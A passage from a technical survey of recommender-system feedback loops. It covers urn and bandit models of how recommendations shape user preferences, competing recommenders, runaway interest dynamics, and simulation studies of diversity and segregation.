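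The advantage disappears when diners like almost everything. If a type's like rates were 0.9 and 0.8, the worse restaurant would need about 130 showings to get its 26th dislike, but only about 33 to get its 26th like.

Deshpande and colleagues ran most of their settings 500 times. When the like rates clearly differed, counting dislikes had the lowest regret, followed by random exploration for √T (about 71) visits and then Balanced Exploration. When all like rates were high, counting dislikes and Balanced Exploration both did much better than random exploration. Counting dislikes also did best in a test of 1,250 runs in which the like rates changed at random after every 50, though random exploration was close behind. It kept its advantage when only 10% of diners initially favoured the first restaurant, as might happen with a new restaurant. Deshpande and colleagues prove no regret bound, so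 the only evidence for the method is these simulations with two types and two restaurants.

A service that wants to shape preferences would have to count feedback differently. A podcast producer, for example, would count a dislike of music as a success, so it would drop an arm after too many votes for type 2.

### Paying users to explore

On many platforms, users choose for themselves, and the operator can only encourage them to try something. *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) models a platform that can attach a fixed payment, such as a coupon, to one item at a time. Without a payment, a user picks an item with probability λ, which rises with the item's past likes. Attaching the payment to that item raises the probability to (λ + G)/(1 + G), where G measures how strongly the payment affects users.

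Their first algorithm has three phases:

1. The platform pays users to try the item with the fewest likes, until every item has q ln T likes, where q is a constant that the operator chooses.
2. It pays for the item with the best observed like rate, until that item has produced at least half of all likes.
3. It stops paying and lets the popularity of that item sustain itself.

The expected regret and total payment grow only logarithmically in T if G and α are both above 1 and q is large enough. A second algorithm achieves the same order of growth without q by dropping an item once its confidence interval falls below another item's.

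In one simulation, the better item has a like rate of 0.5 and the worse one 0.3, but the worse item starts with a popularity score of 100 and the better one with a score of 1. With α = 1.5, only about one user in a thousand would initially choose the better item. A payment with G = 1.5 raises that share to 60%. Averaged over 1,000 runs, regret grew linearly when the platform made no payments and also when it paid only during the first phase, which was not enough to overcome the worse item's initial popularity. When the platform paid in both phases, regret grew like log T.

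Temporary payments work here because strong reinforcement eventually leads every user to the same item. Zhou and colleagues also simulated weaker payments and weaker reinforcement, and regret no longer levelled off when either was too weak. At α = 1 or below, users keep choosing every item, so many go back to the worse item after the payments end.

In the two-type urn with dislikes, a temporary campaign would achieve even less. It could raise the type-1 share for a while, perhaps a very long while in a growing urn, but the share would eventually return to its long-run value under the regular policy, as long as both types sometimes vote for the other.

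### Influence through a hidden state

More recent work drops the countable set of likes that attracts users and allows each choice to affect later rewards in more general ways. Sato and Ito (2025), in *Influential Bandits*, study a model with a similar name to Nadkarni and colleagues' but aim instead to keep total losses low. In their model, showing one arm changes the future losses of the others according to an unknown interaction matrix.

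A standard confidence-bound algorithm can have regret of at least order T²/log² T in this model. Regret can outgrow the number of visits, T, because the loss from a single choice has no fixed ceiling and can build up over time. Linear regret in an ordinary bandit means that the algorithm has failed to learn, but in this model no algorithm can guarantee slower growth. Sato and Ito's algorithm comes close to this limit, with regret of order KT log T for K arms.

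Better guarantees are possible if the influence of past actions fades. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025) assumes a hidden state, which could represent users' current preferences. Each action shifts the state, and the reward depends on the action and the state together. The algorithm first tries random actions to estimate how the state responds, then commits to a planned sequence of actions. Its regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

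Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, reduced this to order √T. For a million visits, the two formulas give 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They assume that an action's effect shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, so only recent actions matter much. Their algorithm divides the run into blocks and treats each block as a single large arm. The first few actions in a block replace the influence of earlier blocks, and the algorithm learns from the rewards that follow. It then updates its estimates and chooses the next block optimistically, much as UCB chooses a single arm.

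In two simulated systems, this algorithm collected rewards faster than explore-then-commit. Its lead was larger in the system where influence faded by about 5% per step than in the one where it faded by 70%. However, the regret bound is relative to the best sequence of actions fixed in advance, and a policy that reacted to what it observed might do better. The proof also assumes that the algorithm can find the exact best block each time, which may require a lot of computation.

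The two-type urn does not fit this framework. In the urn, the effect of a recommendation on the audience depends on who is already in it, while Hwang and colleagues assume that an action shifts the hidden state by the same amount whatever the state is. A growing urn also violates the assumption about how influence fades, because early influence fades only as a power of the number of visits.

*Stay or Stray* (2026) is closer to the urn. It models a majority group and a niche group whose chances of arriving depend on how well the recommender serves them, while the recommender is still learning. The work was motivated by a commercial music service, where users' tendency to leave correlated strongly with how well the recommendations matched their preferences. The paper describes the joint evolution of users' behaviour and the recommender's parameters as largely unexplored.

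None of these papers gives a regret bound for a service that wants to enlarge one group, cannot see users' types, and has users whose dislikes count as votes for the other group. Nadkarni and colleagues name unseen types as a direction for future work. Such a service would have to estimate both the mix of users and the like rates from the same reactions. A fall in likes for podcasts could mean either that its estimate of b11 was too high or that podcast fans had become rarer.

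## More than two types, and more than one recommender

Real services usually offer more than two types of item, and their users can usually use other services. Nadkarni and colleagues extend the urn model to cover both situations, though they prove much less than in the two-type case.

### The update rule for N types

With two types, a dislike can only be a vote for the other type. With more, the model needs a rule for who gains. In the extended model there are N arms and N types, each type has its own favourite arm, and every visit adds one ball:

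- A user who likes an arm adds a ball of the type that favours it.
- A user who dislikes an arm other than their favourite adds a ball of their own type.
- A user who dislikes their favourite adds a ball of one of the other N − 1 types, picked at random with equal chances.

With N = 2 this is the decreasing-influence urn again. Suppose a service wants more type-1 users. A type-1 visitor adds a type-1 ball with probability b11 if the service shows arm 1, and 1 − b1j if it shows a rival arm j. A visitor of another type i does so with probability b_i1 if shown arm 1, and (1 − b_ii)/(N − 1) if shown their own favourite. Any third arm has no chance of producing a type-1 ball. The policy with the best next step, which the paper states as Lemma 5, follows directly:

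- Show type-1 users arm 1 if b11 is larger than 1 − b1j for every rival arm j. Otherwise show them the rival arm they like least.
- Show users of type i arm 1 if b_i1 > (1 − b_ii)/(N − 1). Otherwise show them their own favourite.

Adding more types weakens the case for promoting a type through rejection among other types' fans. Consider music fans who like podcasts 20% of the time and music 60% of the time. If music and podcasts are the only two types, each dislike of music counts as a vote for podcasts, so showing these fans music produces a vote for podcasts 40% of the time, compared with 20% when they are shown a podcast. With four types, a dislike of music helps podcasts only a third of the time, or on about 13% of visits, so showing a podcast works better.

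Extra arms strengthen the case for showing the service's own fans something they dislike. If podcast fans like podcasts 90% of the time and some other item only 5% of the time, showing them the other item produces a type-1 ball with probability 0.95. A large catalogue almost always contains something that podcast fans can't stand, and under Lemma 5, the service should show it to them constantly, which is hard to take seriously as advice.

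Nadkarni and colleagues note that the best policy would look similar if a dislike of the favourite helped the other types in proportion to their numbers. The threshold for type i would then be (1 − b_ii)z1/(1 − z_i), where z1 and z_i are the current shares of types 1 and i. The best arm could therefore change as the population changed, which never happens with two types.

The simulations used three, four and five arms. Every type liked its favourite arm 90% of the time and the others 70% of the time (60% with four arms). At these rates, the policy from Lemma 5 shows arm 1 to everyone. Thompson sampling, which applied the lemma to randomly drawn like rates, stayed close to the policy that knew the true rates. It brought type 1 to about 80% of the population in all three cases. The update rule implies a long-run share for type 1 of 87.5% with three or five arms and 86% with four. Under the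 personalising policy, all types would end up equally common.

The paper gives no guarantees about how the population shifts when there are more than two types, and it leaves the analysis of regret open. The simulated cases are also easy, because arm 1 converts every other type directly and at the same rate.

### When the best next step leads to the wrong place

With two types, the policy with the best next step also gives the largest long-run share, but with three types its long-run share can be far below the largest possible. The example below adds ambient sound to the audio service as arm 3. It is a new calculation from the update rule, not one of the paper's simulations.

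| | Podcasts | Music | Ambient sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast fan (type 1) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Music fan (type 2) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Ambient fan (type 3) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

Under the policy in Lemma 5, the recommender shows podcasts to podcast fans and music fans. It shows ambient sound to ambient fans, because they never like podcasts but dislike ambient sound 2% of the time. Half of those dislikes count for podcasts, so each ambient fan has a 1% chance of adding a type-1 ball. The next table gives the probability that each visitor adds a ball of each type.

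| Lemma 5 policy | Adds type 1 | Adds type 2 | Adds type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast fan, shown podcasts | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Music fan, shown podcasts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ambient fan, shown ambient sound | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The population balances when each type's share of new balls equals its share of the urn. For type 3 this means 0.05z1 = 0.02z3, so z3 = 2.5z1. For type 2 it means 0.05z1 + 0.01z3 = 0.9z2, so z2 = z1/12. Since the shares add up to 1, the population is 28% podcast fans, 2% music fans and 70% ambient fans.

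Now suppose the service shows music to ambient fans. They never add a type-1 ball, so the next step is slightly worse. But nine times in ten they add a type-2 ball, and music fans are easy to convert.

| Detour through music | Adds type 1 | Adds type 2 | Adds type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast fan, shown podcasts | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Music fan, shown podcasts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ambient fan, shown music | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

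The balance conditions become 0.05z1 = 0.9z3 and 0.05z1 + 0.9z3 = 0.9z2. They give z3 = z1/18 and z2 = z1/9, so podcast fans make up 6/7 of the population, or 86%. No other fixed policy does better with these like rates.

The detour gives up one type-1 vote per hundred visits by ambient fans, and it recovers the loss quickly. If the urn starts with 33 balls of each colour, the detour has the higher expected number of type-1 balls from the fourth visit on. The expected type-1 shares develop as follows:

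| Visits | Lemma 5 policy | Detour through music |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 47% | 86% |
| Long run | 28% | 86% |

Under Lemma 5, the share of podcast fans rises to about 56% as music fans convert, then falls as podcast fans switch to ambient sound and stay there. It falls so slowly that no real service would run long enough for it to reach 28%. An operator who checked after 1,000 visits would probably think the policy was working, although the share would already be 20 percentage points higher under the detour.

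With two types, every ball that isn't type 1 is type 2, so a vote for type 1 is the only kind of progress. With three types, a ball's value also depends on how easily its type converts later, so the service has to plan several steps ahead. Learning the like rates better won't help if the service then applies Lemma 5 to them. Regret as Nadkarni and colleagues define it wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it compares a policy with the best next step on the same population. It would be zero for the policy that ends at 28% and would keep growing for the one that ends at 86%.

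### Two recommenders with opposite goals

Suppose the podcast producer's audio service gets a competitor owned by a record label. The producer wants as many podcast fans as possible, and the label wants as many music fans. There are again two arms and two types. Users may turn against a service that keeps showing them things they dislike, so Nadkarni and colleagues track each service's popularity as well as users' tastes.

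The popularity matrix holds four scores, with one row per type of user and one column per service. Each visit now works like this:

1. A user arrives, and the urn determines their type.
2. The user picks a service with probability proportional to its score among users of that type. If podcast fans' scores are 30 for the producer and 10 for the label, a podcast fan goes to the producer three times in four.
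3. The service shows an arm, and the user likes or dislikes it.
4. A like adds 1 to that service's score among users of that type, and a dislike adds 1 to the competitor's score. The reaction also updates the urn as before.

Each service follows its own shaping policy. Because a vote for podcasts is a vote lost for music, the label shows each type of user the arm that the producer does not.

The paper simulates four sets of like rates for 1,000 visits each. The policies in the table follow from the two-type rule, and the percentages are long-run values calculated from the update rules.

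| Like rates | Producer's policy | Label's policy | Podcast fans' visits that go to the producer | Music fans' visits that go to the producer | Type-1 share | Type-1 share if the producer were alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 | Favourites | Less favoured arm | 86% | 67% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | Less favoured arm | Favourites | 25% | 12.5% | 33% | 75% |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | Podcasts for all | Music for all | 62.5% | 33% | 47% | 67% |
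| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Music for all | Podcasts for all | 33% | 67% | 50% | 67% |

In the first two rows, one service gives all users their favourite and the other does the opposite. The service that gives users their favourite becomes more popular with both types. That service is the producer with the first set of like rates and the label with the second. The producer has no reason to change anything, since the same policy wins both users and votes.

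In the last two rows, each service shows everyone one arm, so the audience splits by taste. When the producer shows podcasts, podcast fans mostly go to the producer and music fans to the label. In the last row, both types are hard to please, so the producer promotes podcasts by showing music for people to reject. Its regular visitors are then mostly music fans, while podcast fans prefer the label's service.

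Each row of the popularity matrix is an urn, so its balance point has the same form as before. With the first set of like rates, podcast fans dislike 10% of what they see at the producer's service and 60% at the label's, so the producer's long-run share of their visits is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.6), or 86%. Nadkarni and colleagues write that in the third case the "vast majority" of each type settles with a different service, but their rule implies a much weaker split, with 62.5% of podcast fans' visits going to one service and 67% of music fans' going to the other.

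Competition protects users in this model. Because the two policies are opposites, users of each type can always find their favourite at one of the services, and they go there more than half the time. In the second row, a producer without a competitor would get 15 likes per 100 recommendations and raise podcast fans to 75% of the population. When the label competes with the producer, users give 73 likes per 100 recommendations, and podcast fans make up 33% of the population.

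### What the two services are not trying to do

Both services in these simulations aim only to shape the population's tastes, and they face no penalty for losing users. If they aimed only for popularity, both would show each user their favourite. Nadkarni and colleagues ask whether some pair of strategies balances the two aims, but they derive no equilibrium.

For services that care only about the long-run mix and keep their policies fixed, the popularity rule gives an answer. Take one type of user, and suppose the label always shows them an arm they like with probability c, where c is below 1. The producer wants them to see the other arm, which they like with probability b, and shows it on a fraction y of their visits to the producer's service. The fraction of all this type's visits that end with the producer's chosen arm is then

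(1 − c)y/(2(1 − c) + y(c − b)).

This rises with y whatever b is, so the producer does best by always showing that arm, even if users hate it. The same reasoning applies to the label. Neither can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two shaping policies form a Nash equilibrium.

At that equilibrium, the producer can end up with few visits, such as only 17% of the total in the second row of the table. If it copied the label and showed everyone their favourite, the producer would get half of all visits, but the share of podcast fans would fall from 33% to 25%. The better choice depends on the value of a visit relative to a converted user, which the model doesn't specify. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest adding separate rewards, such as advertising money for shaping opinions and income from keeping current users.

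As in the urn with one service, users never leave altogether, so a listener whom both services disappoint just keeps moving between them.

### Later models of competing recommenders

Most later models let users change services but keep their tastes fixed. In *Decoupled Recommender Systems*, Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (2025) simulated 600 people based on users in the MovieLens film-rating dataset. A tenth of them had a strong interest in Westerns. Everyone started with a mainstream recommender, and a second one offered only Westerns. At the end of each 30-day cycle, users could switch if their recent recommendations had been too poor. Fans of Westerns became much better off, and other users were hardly affected.

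In another version, users chose between the recommenders with a bandit algorithm of their own, upper confidence bound. Mainstream users then spent some time trying the Western service, where they had to click on a Western. This gave the maker of Westerns extra clicks from people with little interest in them. Buhayh and colleagues keep tastes fixed, but in an urn model those clicks would have created new fans.

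User choice can also leave a service with data that doesn't represent the whole population. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models users who each go to a habitual service with probability τ and otherwise to whichever service predicts their tastes best. Each service learns only from the users it gets. Serving them better makes it less attractive to everyone else, so it never collects the data it would need to serve the others well. Narang and colleagues prove that when τ is at least 1/2, some markets end with a service that performs arbitrarily badly on the population as a whole, even though a model that serves everyone well exists.

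They also tested a remedy in which a service learns from its competitors' predictions for people who don't use it. On MovieLens data with five simulated services, this reduced one service's average squared error across all users from about 6.2 to 3.5. They derived users' habits by grouping people with similar tastes, not from records of which services people use.

The popularity scores in the urn model assume that users can judge a service by the items it shows them. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) study platforms that can exaggerate how well an item suits a user. A software agent compares the offers for the user, but learns the true match only for the item the user consumes. If the agent keeps no record of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect match, so the agent can only choose at random. Keeping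 a record for each platform helps, but the number of interactions needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In a test based on Amazon data, users with such agents still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

Models in which rivals try to change people's opinions tend to leave out people's choice of which service to use. In *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, Gentil and Bhaya (2026) consider several campaigns that try to shift opinions in a social network, where people listen to their neighbours but may stay attached to their first views. Each campaign balances its distance from its goal at the next step against the effort it uses. They prove that this contest has exactly one Nash equilibrium at each step, however much the goals conflict.

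Rival campaigns can waste effort by cancelling each other out. Suppose two campaigns push a single person, whose opinion is 0, towards +1 and −1. Each campaign's loss is the squared distance between the opinion and its goal, plus half the square of its effort. In equilibrium they push with strengths 2 and −2, so the opinion stays at 0 and each has a loss of 3. If neither had pushed, the opinion would also be 0, but each loss would be only 1. People in this model can't walk away from a campaign that annoys them, whereas walking away is users' main protection in the popularity model.

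### Split audiences on real platforms

A theoretical result partly supports the two patterns in the popularity simulations. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) studies groups of users who move towards the service that works best for them while each service retrains on its current users. In this setting, every stable outcome is either segmented, with each group at a single service, or balanced, with some groups spread over services that suit them equally well. The urn model produces only partial segmentation, because each disappointment at the better service makes a user more likely to return to the worse one.

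Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, looked for such splits in political news links from six social media platforms around the 2020 and 2024 US elections. They scored active users from extreme left to extreme right based on the news sites they shared. In 2024, Bluesky's users leaned strongly left and Truth Social's were far to the right. Twitter had lost left-leaning users since 2020 and gained right-leaning ones. The combined distribution of Twitter and Bluesky users in 2024 resembled Twitter's in 2020.

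Two findings suggest that users moved between platforms more than they changed their minds, although on one platform alone this would look like a change of taste. First, among people active on Twitter in both years, views became more varied within each camp without drifting towards the other side. Second, the pattern of news sites that got the most engagement on Twitter in 2020 was closer to Bluesky's in 2024 (a similarity of 0.61, where 1 means identical) than to Twitter's in 2024 (0.48). Di Martino and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of the combined distributions is only qualitative. The data also can't separate the effect of recommendations from other reasons for leaving, such as changes in moderation.

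## When each user's own interest feeds on exposure

In the urn model of Nadkarni and colleagues, the numbers of podcast fans and music fans change, but a podcast fan's like rates stay fixed. Another family of models follows a single user, whose interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the user ignores the item. Tastes in these models tend to become extreme instead of settling somewhere in between.

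### One user and one item

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which is positive if the user is interested and negative if not. It has no upper or lower limit. When the system shows the item, the user clicks with probability

φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^−μ).

This S-shaped function, the sigmoid, gives a click rate of 50% for an interest of 0, 73% for 1, 95% for 3 and 27% for −1. In the paper's simulations, a click raises interest by a step δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. Interest in items that are not shown stays the same. The expected change at each showing is therefore δ(2φ(μ) − 1), which is positive when μ is above zero and negative when it is below.

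Suppose δ is 0.01 for podcasts and the audio service shows a podcast at every visit. The table gives two listeners' approximate click rates, calculated from the expected change.

| Podcasts shown so far | Listener who starts at μ = 1 | Listener who starts at μ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 100 | 83% | 17% |
| 200 | 91% | 9% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

Luck matters for listeners whose interest starts near zero. A listener who starts at 0.1 clicks on 52.5% of podcasts at first. In the model, this listener's interest has about an 84% chance of eventually rising without limit, and otherwise it falls without limit. For a starting interest of 0.2, the chance of a rise is about 98%.

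The overall click rate can stay the same despite this split. If 1,000 listeners start with interests spread evenly between −1 and 1, they click on half of all podcasts. In the end, about half of the listeners click on nearly every podcast and the rest on almost none, so the overall rate is still 50%.

### Weak and strong degeneracy

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit, even if it later returns. Interest is strongly degenerate if that distance tends to infinity, meaning that it eventually stays above any limit. With several items, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in interest in each item. If a fair coin toss moved interest in one item up or down by a fixed amount at each visit, interest would be weakly but not strongly degenerate, because it would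 pass every level but keep returning to its starting point.

Theorem 1 gives conditions for weak degeneracy. There must be a threshold such that the next showing can raise interest whenever interest is at or above it, and can lower interest whenever interest is at or below it. The probabilities of these changes must also vary continuously with interest. A long enough run of steps in one direction would then carry interest out of any limited range. The chance of such a run may be tiny, but within that range it never falls below a fixed minimum, so if the showings continue forever, such a run eventually happens.

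These conditions are mild enough to cover users who get bored. Suppose each click lowers interest by 0.01 and each ignored showing raises it by 0.01. Interest then hovers around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the click rate stays near 50%. In principle, interest eventually passes every level, but reaching an extreme one would take astronomically long, so weak degeneracy alone is little cause for concern.

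Theorem 2 gives conditions for strong degeneracy, in which interest tends to plus or minus infinity. In addition to the conditions of Theorem 1, the steps must have a maximum size, and the average step must be above some positive constant when interest is high enough and below some negative constant when it is low enough. Once interest is far enough from zero, it has a better than even chance of never returning, and if it does return, it has another chance to escape. The sigmoid model meets these conditions whenever δ is positive. At an interest of 3, the average step is 0.9δ.

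### Why the urn settles and interest does not

An appendix to the paper by Jiang and colleagues covers a simpler rule that links the two kinds of model:

new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b.

Interest settles at −b/k if k is between −2 and 0, but if k is positive, it moves further and further from that point unless it starts exactly there.

The expected type-1 share in the constant-influence urn follows the same rule, with k = −(d1 + d2)/N0 and b = d2/N0. Here k is negative, and the long-run share is −b/k = d2/(d1 + d2). In the sigmoid model, interest near zero follows the rule with b = 0 and k = δ/2, which is positive.

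The signs differ because negative reactions behave differently in the two models. In the audio service's urn, podcast fans dislike 10% of podcasts no matter how many fans there are, so the push back towards music grows with their number. In the sigmoid model, that push fades as a listener's interest grows, because the listener ignores 27% of podcasts at an interest of 1, 5% at 3 and less than 1% at 5.

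Items also compete in the urn model but not in the sigmoid model, where ignoring a podcast lowers a listener's interest in podcasts without raising their interest in music. A listener in the sigmoid model can therefore end up liking both or neither.

Users' tastes still tend towards extremes when later recommendations have less influence. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes and each item as arrows of length 1. The affinity c between user and item ranges from −1, when the arrows point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point the same way. Each recommendation turns the user's arrow towards an item with positive affinity and away from one with negative affinity.

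If the system keeps recommending one item, 1/c² − 1 shrinks by a factor of (1 + η)² each time, where c is the user's affinity for the item and η is the step size. With η = 0.1, an affinity of 0.1 grows to 0.56 after 20 recommendations and to more than 0.99 after 50. If the step size starts at 1 and shrinks as 1/(t + 1), the affinity still tends to 1, reaching 0.98 after 50 recommendations.

Maximising affinity is almost trivial in this model. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a system can keep its total regret below a constant by finding any item with positive affinity and repeating it. A system can therefore have low regret even if it completely changes the user's original tastes. They contrast this loop with boredom, where exposure reduces interest.

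### How the recommender changes the speed

Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items to measure how much the choice of recommender matters. The system showed five items at each of 5,000 steps, and the user could click on any number of them. Starting interests were random values between −1 and 1. The measure of speed was the distance between the user's current and original interests, divided by the number of steps. Averaged over 30 runs, the five recommenders ranked as follows, from fastest to slowest:

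1. The optimal oracle knows the step δ for every item and shows the five items with the largest.
2. The oracle knows the user's current interests and shows the five highest.
3. Thompson sampling learns from the user's clicks.
4. UCB also learns from clicks.
5. The random recommender picks any five items.

The optimal oracle was by far the fastest. The random recommender's long-run speed is about a tenth of the optimal oracle's, according to a rough calculation from the model. Under every recommender except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

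Jiang and colleagues drew δ from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest, as with the bored user above. They state that under Theorem 2 interest in every item runs to an extreme, but the theorem does not cover these items. The optimal oracle also chooses items regardless of whether the user initially likes them. On average, half of its five picks start with negative interest, and showing them mostly drives that interest further down. The oracle changes tastes fastest but, contrary to the paper's description, does not maximise clicks.

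Exploration slows the drift when it spreads exposure over many items. The random recommender shows each of the 100 items at only 5% of steps, while the oracle can show a favourite at every step.

But exploration can also speed up the drift by revealing which items have the strongest effect. Suppose a system has room for one item. Interest in item A starts at 0.9 and grows in steps of 0.002, while interest in item B starts at 0.6 and grows in steps of 0.009. An oracle would show A forever. If small errors in its estimates sometimes lead it to show B, interest in B can overtake interest in A, and the system then promotes the item that changes the user faster. Jiang and colleagues found this effect when they added random noise to the oracle's estimates in runs of 20,000 steps. Adding some noise sped up the drift, but adding more slowed it again.

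Larger pools of items slowed UCB, Thompson sampling and the random recommender, but sped up both oracles, since a larger pool is more likely to contain items with a strong effect. UCB shows every item once before it repeats any, which takes the first 2,000 steps when there are 10,000 items.

Lankireddy analyses a contextual bandit whose users are drawn towards whatever it recommends, and finds that algorithms that exploit more can polarise those users. This is consistent with the slower drift under random recommendations, but the results for the noisy oracle show that more randomness does not always reduce drift.

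### Why the supply of new items must keep up

If the pool's size is fixed, making it large only delays the drift. To rule the drift out, a system has to limit how often it shows each item, which requires a steady supply of new items. With five showings per step, there are 5T showings in T steps, so if the pool grows more slowly than in proportion to T, the average number of showings per item grows without limit.

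Jiang and colleagues conclude that the system must then show at least one item infinitely often. Strictly, it could avoid this by showing the first item once, the second twice, the third three times and so on, retiring each one afterwards. But the number of showings per item would have no upper limit, so interest in later items could drift further and further. The number of items must therefore grow at least in proportion to time to rule out unlimited drift.

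Adding new items is not enough to stop a user's interests from changing, because a system can ignore those items. A further simulation, averaged over 10 runs of 10,000 steps, started with a pool of 100 items and grew it at different rates. Both oracles kept changing the user's interests even when five new items arrived at every step. Thompson sampling stopped changing them when the pool grew that fast, but not when it grew in proportion to the square root of time.

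UCB and the random recommender appeared to stop even with square-root growth, but probably only because the runs were short. By the end of a run, the random recommender would have shown each of the oldest items about 130 times, and that number would keep rising in a longer run. With five new items per step, it would have shown each of the oldest items only about six times by the end, and about eleven times after a million steps.

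In the model, an "item" can also be a category, which limits the remedy. A podcast service may add thousands of episodes a day, but if listeners become attached to podcasts as a format, the relevant pool still has only two items, podcasts and music.

### Noise and forgotten interests

Real interests fluctuate for reasons unrelated to recommendations. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, tested whether such fluctuations stop the drift. They drew step sizes between 0 and 0.01, so a click never lowered interest.

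In Khritankov and Pilkevich's first version, a random number between −w and w shifts the user's interest only at the moment of choice. If the underlying interest is 1 and w is 10, the average click rate falls from 73% without noise to 55%. That is still above 50%, so interest still tends to rise. They prove that this noise does not prevent the loop if the system eventually settles on the same items. In 30 runs of 2,000 steps with Thompson sampling, interest grew at all six noise levels from 0 to 10, though more slowly with more noise.

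In the second version, users sometimes lose interest. At each step, with probability q, the user's interest restarts from a new random value or moves part of the way back. A number s between 0 and 1 gives the fraction of the old interest that survives. The average interest then stays below

average step × (1/((1 − s)q) − 1).

The average step is 0.005. If users forget completely (s = 0) once every 100 steps on average, the limit is about 0.5, which means a click rate of 62%. If they forget once every 1,000 steps, the limit is about 5 and the click rate is 99%. Forgetting therefore has to be frequent to make a practical difference. The limit held in simulations of 5,000 steps with Thompson sampling, random choice, an oracle and a policy that explored 10% of the time.

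The restarts prevent strong degeneracy but not weak degeneracy, since interest can still exceed any level during a long enough stretch without a restart. Like a growing pool, they work by limiting how much exposure can reinforce any one interest, whereas momentary noise leaves the accumulated interest in place.

### One user's diversity and the population's

A model of one user cannot show whether users become more alike. Recent simulations with many users measure the similarity between users separately from the variety of each user's choices, and one often rises while the other falls.

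Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated two years of purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers. Each simulated customer bought as many items each day as the real customer had, choosing each item either from 20 recommendations or from their own shortlist of popular, familiar and new products. The adoption rate is the fraction of choices that came from the recommendations. The recommender was retrained every month.

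The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over products and approaches 1 when one product gets nearly all of them. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, the average coefficient for individual customers fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm, so their purchases became more even on average. But diversity across all customers combined fell by up to 28%.

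Both happened at once under the algorithm LightGCN, which recommended almost only the 20 most popular product categories. As a result, each customer spread their purchases more evenly, but over the same 20 categories as everyone else. The overlap between customers' purchases rose by 110%, whereas it fell by 33% under another algorithm, NeuMF.

A customer's purchases can be more even without being more varied, because the individual coefficient covers only products that the customer has bought. A customer who buys coffee five times and tea five times has a coefficient of 0. One who buys coffee five times and five other products once each has a coefficient of 0.33, and so counts as less diverse despite buying six products instead of two.

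In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tracked the same measures monthly for 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm, using eight recommenders. After two years, individual consumption was again generally more even at high adoption rates, but at every fixed adoption rate it became less even over time. They conclude that the gain in individual diversity is an illusion and that the feedback loop steadily narrows what people consume.

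The recommender cannot be the only cause of this decline, because the decline also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, when customers ignore the recommender entirely. The simulated customers create their own feedback loop, because 40% of each shortlist comes from the products they have bought most often and another 40% from current bestsellers. Comparing adoption rates gives better evidence of the recommender's effect. On Amazon, one algorithm raised the Gini coefficient for all customers combined from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 with full adoption. The changes on Last.fm were much smaller, and the overlap between listeners rose by at most about 15%.

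*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated restaurant recommendations for 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four US metropolitan areas. The residents kept their real daily schedules, recorded by GPS, but always followed the recommendations when they ate out. One version of each recommender retrained weekly for about three years, and a control version trained only once, so comparing the two can isolate the effect of retraining.

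With retraining, 21% to 71% of food venues had no visits from the simulated residents in the final months, compared with 5% to 30% without it. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the unvisited venues. It has this effect because the recommender learns only from the previous four months, so a venue that nobody visits in that time drops out of the recommendations.

Weng and colleagues also measured income segregation, on a scale from 0 for someone who spends equal time around all four income groups to 1 for someone who meets only one. The table gives the results for Boston with retraining.

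| Basis of the recommendations | Unvisited venues | Income segregation |
|---|---|---|
| The resident's own past visits | 46% | 0.353 |
| Venues similar to those the resident has visited | 21% | 0.283 |
| Visits by similar people | 62% | 0.225 |
| The whole population's movements | 47% | 0.182 |
| Residents' real visits, without a recommender | – | 0.291 |

The two methods that relied most on other people's visits brought income groups together, but did so by sending everyone to the same places. Across the four areas, residents' visits overlapped 4.4 to 6.2 times as much as in reality. Nobody's tastes change in this simulation, so a recommender can concentrate demand without changing preferences.

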